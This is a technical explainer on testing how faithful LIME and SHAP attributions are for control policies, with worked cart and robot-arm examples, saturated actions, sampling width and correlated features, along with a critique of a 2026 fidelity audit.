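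The deletion test resembles XRL-Bench's masking test. It replaces the top-ranked features, for example with their averages, and checks whether the output changes by a large amount. For a torque, the absolute change is the sensible measure, because neither direction counts as support for the action. The test uses only the ranking, so it can't show whether the attributions have the right size. Unlike the feature-hiding test of Engelhardt and colleagues, it doesn't measure the return over whole episodes.

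Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, does test the sizes:

INFD = average over I of (φ·I − [a(x) − a(x − I)])²

Here I is a random change to the state, and φ·I is the change in the action that the attributions predict. A lower value means the attributions are more faithful. This form suits attributions that are slopes. For attributions that are contributions, the test replaces features with background values and compares the sum of those features' attributions with the resulting change in the action.

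Run-to-run noise with a mean of zero always increases the expected infidelity. If each of d attributions has a noise variance of s², and the perturbation I changes each standardised feature independently with a standard deviation of 1, the noise adds d·s² to the expected infidelity. For the robot arm's eight features and a variance of 0.0020, that is 0.016. Roughness that comes from the policy does not necessarily increase infidelity.

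The tests can disagree even when both explanations are exact. When the cart is at its average distance, x₁ = 1, and its velocity is x₂ = 1, the force is 1 newton. LIME's slopes for x₁ and x₂ are then 2 and −1, and the SHAP values are 0 and 1.

| Test | LIME's slopes | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Change in force when the top feature takes its average value (higher is better) | 0 | 1 |
| Infidelity for nudges of 0.1, treating both lists as slopes (lower is better) | 0 | 0.08 |
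| Infidelity for replacement by averages, after converting the slopes into contributions (lower is better) | 0 | 0 |

LIME fails the first test because the feature with the steepest slope is already at its average, and SHAP fails the second because its values aren't slopes. Only the third test checks each method's list against the quantity that list is meant to measure.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible among infidelity, deletion and sufficiency. Sufficiency tests whether the top-ranked features alone preserve the model's output. The paper argues that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model.

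### Why the exact sum proves nothing

Satisfying Kernel SHAP's sum rule is not evidence of fidelity. The rule is built into the regression, so it holds even when the method has sampled very few coalitions and every attribution is badly wrong. In the original example, the correct contributions to the cart's force of 5 newtons are 4 and 1, but 1 and 4, or −20 and 25, have the same sum. Adjusting a single attribution is enough to make any list satisfy the rule.

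In terms of infidelity, the sum rule tests only the change to the state that replaces every feature at once, so it doesn't test how the total is divided among the features.

Even an exact SHAP value may not show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the action. With one feature, the SHAP value is the action at the explained state minus the average action. Two policies can agree on both quantities and still have opposite slopes at that state. More generally, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, methods that satisfy a sum rule and are linear in the model, such as SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They recommend defining the question first, since repeated evaluations of the model may then answer it directly. For example,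 to learn whether a torque rises with velocity, one can raise the velocity slightly and call the policy again.

### A controller at its limit

Slopes and contributions differ most when an action has reached its limit, which is common in trained controllers. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde et al., 2021) found that policies free to choose any action in a range often chose its minimum or maximum. Policies restricted to those two values performed about as well on most of the simulated tasks. Penalising large actions can make policies choose these extremes less often.

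Suppose the cart's motor can produce at most 3 newtons in either direction. In the original state, where x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the formula 2x₁ − x₂ gives 5, so the motor delivers 3 newtons.

A narrow LIME fit might draw its samples around this state with a tenth of each feature's standard deviation. The force before limiting then varies around 5 newtons with a standard deviation of 0.30, so practically every sample is limited to 3 newtons and both slopes are zero. With the full standard deviations, about a quarter of the samples fall below the limit, and the slopes are 0.50 and −0.25.

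For SHAP, let the background be a single average state, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, where the force is 0. With only the distance known, the formula gives 4 and the motor delivers 3. With only the velocity known, the force is 1. With both known, it is 3. The SHAP values are therefore

φ₁ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(3 − 1) = 2.5

φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(3 − 3) = 0.5

| Question | Method | Distance | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
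| What would a small change in the state do to the force? | Narrow LIME | 0 | 0 |
| How does the force respond on average over a wide range of states? | Wide LIME | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Why is the force 3 newtons instead of 0? | Kernel SHAP | 2.5 | 0.5 |

All three answers are correct. An engineer who wants to know whether sensor noise will disturb the motor needs the first, and one who wants to know why the motor is at full power needs the last. The velocity's SHAP value of 0.5 needs careful interpretation, because returning only the velocity to its average would leave the force at 3 newtons. The 0.5 comes entirely from the ordering in which the velocity becomes known first, before the distance has brought the force to its limit.

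The fidelity tests disagree in the same way. The zero slopes predict the effect of small nudges perfectly. In the deletion test, replacing the distance cuts the force by 2 newtons and replacing the velocity does nothing. This agrees with SHAP's ranking, while the two zero slopes don't rank the inputs. R² can't settle the disagreement, because all the sampled forces are equal and its formula becomes 0/0.

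Narrow LIME is also perfectly smooth as long as the force stays well above the limit. The SHAP values still change there. If the velocity rises from 1 to 1.2, the contributions go from 2.5 and 0.5 to 2.6 and 0.4.

### Choosing how local to be

Zero coefficients can also be an artefact of a kernel that is too narrow. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME with its bins turned off to explain a random forest trained on wine data. When they reduced the kernel width to 0.1, nearly all the weight fell on the explained input and every coefficient became zero. To distinguish this failure from a saturated action, one can change the state slightly and check whether the action changes.

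Their method, s-LIME (not the S-LIME of Zhou, Hooker and Wang), avoids the collapse by sampling directly from the chosen neighbourhood, much as GLIME does. As the neighbourhood narrows, its coefficients approach the model's gradient. The best average R² was 0.97 for s-LIME and 0.72 for LIME on a neural network trained on diabetes data, and 0.79 and 0.31 on one trained on criminal-justice records. Decision trees showed no such gain because their output is flat almost everywhere, so a very local gradient is zero.

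A high R² is easier to reach in a small neighbourhood because any smooth function is nearly linear there. These scores therefore don't show that the narrowest explanation is the most useful. The best width also varied by a factor of 200 across the three inputs that Gaudel and colleagues plotted for a deep network on time series.

By the infidelity measure, the most faithful sampling width is the size of the disturbances one cares about. If the changes I are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the slopes that minimise infidelity are exactly those of unbinned LIME with samples of standard deviation s around the explained state.

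The earlier policy with a step at zero shows the effect at x = 1, where LIME's slope is 0.00 with a width of 0.1 and 0.24 with a width of 1.

| LIME's sampling width | Infidelity for disturbances of 0.1 | Infidelity for disturbances of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.100 |

The wider and smoother explanation is more faithful for large disturbances, which sometimes cross the step, and less faithful for small ones.

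Yeh and colleagues prove that Shapley values, too, minimise infidelity for one kind of change, in which groups of features are replaced and the groups are weighted as in Kernel SHAP. Their experiments confirmed this. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, generalise the point with a "no free lunch" theorem. They treat LIME and Kernel SHAP as linear approximations over different neighbourhoods. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best single linear model over all inputs. For a linear policy this lower limit is zero, so one explanation can fit every neighbourhood.

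Moderate smoothing sometimes improves both properties. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues averaged gradients over noisy copies of the image, which cut sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But on ImageNet photographs, the explanation with the lowest infidelity, 0.04, had the highest sensitivity, 1.33. (It was designed to minimise infidelity for the type of change in the test.)

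Smoothing can also make an attribution both less faithful and less smooth. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) found this for LIME and SmoothGrad on an exponential function. Blurring eˣ with a width of δ multiplies its slope by e^(δ²/2), or 1.65 for δ = 1. This moves the slopes away from the true gradient and increases the differences between states by the same factor. For x³, blurring adds 3δ² to every slope, so the explanations become less accurate and no smoother. These functions have no maximum slope, unlike the policies for which a wide neighbourhood guarantees smooth explanations. A controller whose torque rises steeply before reaching its limit could still behave this way over a moderate range of widths.

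### An audit that combines both properties

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, August 2026) scored SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. The audit used 253 records with 83 features and explained 30 test cases per model. The SHAP method was Kernel SHAP for the neural network and TreeSHAP for the two tree ensembles.

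Robustness is 1 minus the average divergence between an explanation and those of ten slightly altered inputs, so a score near 1 means that the explanation hardly changed. Fidelity has the formula

F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top k features)| / |f(x)|

By this formula, a score near 1 means that removing the top features hardly changed the prediction, which suggests that the explanation chose the wrong features. But in the paper's text, a score near 1 counts as good. The results fit the formula. On the neural network, LIME's score fell from 0.984 to 0.734 as the number of removed features rose from 3 to 82. Removing more features should change the prediction more, so a lower score must mean a larger change.

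The table therefore converts the fidelity scores for the top three features into the change in the prediction, where higher is better.

| Model | Robustness, SHAP | Robustness, LIME | Change without top three, SHAP | Change without top three, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.902 | 0.700 | 14.2% | 12.5% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.978 | 0.658 | 38.0% | 37.8% |
| Neural network | 0.694 | 0.738 | 16.1% | 1.6% |

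On the neural network, LIME was slightly more robust, but removing SHAP's top three features changed the prediction ten times as much as removing LIME's. The larger change suggests that SHAP's features mattered more to the prediction, but Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that LIME's top three were the important ones. Their "Trust Score", the average of robustness and fidelity, is 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP on this network. Counting a larger change in the prediction as higher fidelity instead gives about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP.

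With the printed formula, an explainer that always named the same irrelevant features would have a Trust Score close to 1. A similar effect may have raised SHAP's robustness score for XGBoost, which was 0.978. TreeSHAP returned only zeros for some cases, and the audit added a tiny constant to each attribution so that it could calculate the divergence. Two lists of zeros therefore counted as identical.

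The robustness scores also include sampling noise, and the audit reports no repeated explanations of unchanged inputs that would measure it. Kernel SHAP's lower robustness on the neural network, which has 83 features, is therefore weak evidence about a controller with eight.

### States the policy never visits

A fidelity test compares an explanation with the policy's output on altered states, but some of those states may be impossible. In Burger's census experiment, an anomaly detector flagged 35.9 percent of LIME's standard samples, compared with 10.1 percent of unseen real records. LIME's error on real neighbouring records was 0.0172 with these standard samples and 0.0064 with samples from nearby records. The two kinds of sample also differed in spread, so unrealistic combinations may not explain the whole difference in error.

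Kernel SHAP's hybrid states cause the same problem. Suppose one of the robot arm's joint angles, q, fully determines its distance to the lever, d, and the units make the two equal. Both average zero and are now 2. The three policies below produce the same action, 4, and would behave identically in every state the arm can reach. Each cell gives the attribution of q, then d.

| Policy | LIME's slopes | Kernel SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Causal SHAP |
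|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2d | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| a = 2q | 2, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| a = 12d − 10q | −10, 12 | −20, 24 | 2, 2 | −8, 12 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP distinguish the policies only because they query states in which q and d differ. The resulting attributions help predict what happens when a sensor fails, since the third policy would react very strongly to a wrong distance reading, but they are misleading as a description of normal operation, where the −20 and 24 always apply together.

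Conditional SHAP fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones, so its attributions describe the information in the features rather than how the network uses them. Knowing either q or d is then as good as knowing both, so each receives half the credit, even when the network uses only one of them.

Causal SHAP instead models what would happen if someone set the known features to their current values. Setting the joint angle moves the arm and so changes the distance, but setting the distance, for example by moving the lever, does not change the joint angle. The joint angle therefore gets credit in the first policy for its indirect effect through the distance, while the distance gets no credit in the second.

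Results conflict on whether these variants are smoother. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), versions of SHAP that account for correlated features tend to produce smoother attributions, but the DynSHAP results mostly showed the opposite. Correlation also causes another kind of instability, because retraining can turn the first policy into the second without changing the arm's behaviour. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across retrained models and free of ties.

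On the real arm, Remman and colleagues found that causal SHAP generally attributed less to the distances and more to the joint angles than Kernel SHAP did. While the arm was pulling the lever, the two distances made up more than half of Kernel SHAP's total for three of the four action dimensions. Remman and colleagues consider the causal version closer to human intuition because the policy controls the joints, but they did not test its fidelity.

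Causal SHAP also depends on a user-supplied causal ordering. The software required Remman and colleagues to list the target angle as a possible cause of every other feature, although it influences none of them, and to let the arm's joints influence the gripper. At the moment of grasping, Kernel SHAP rated the lever's current angle the most important feature and causal SHAP rated it the least important, probably because that angle came last in the ordering. A mistaken ordering can misplace credit this way without any visible sign, because the attributions still add up to the action.
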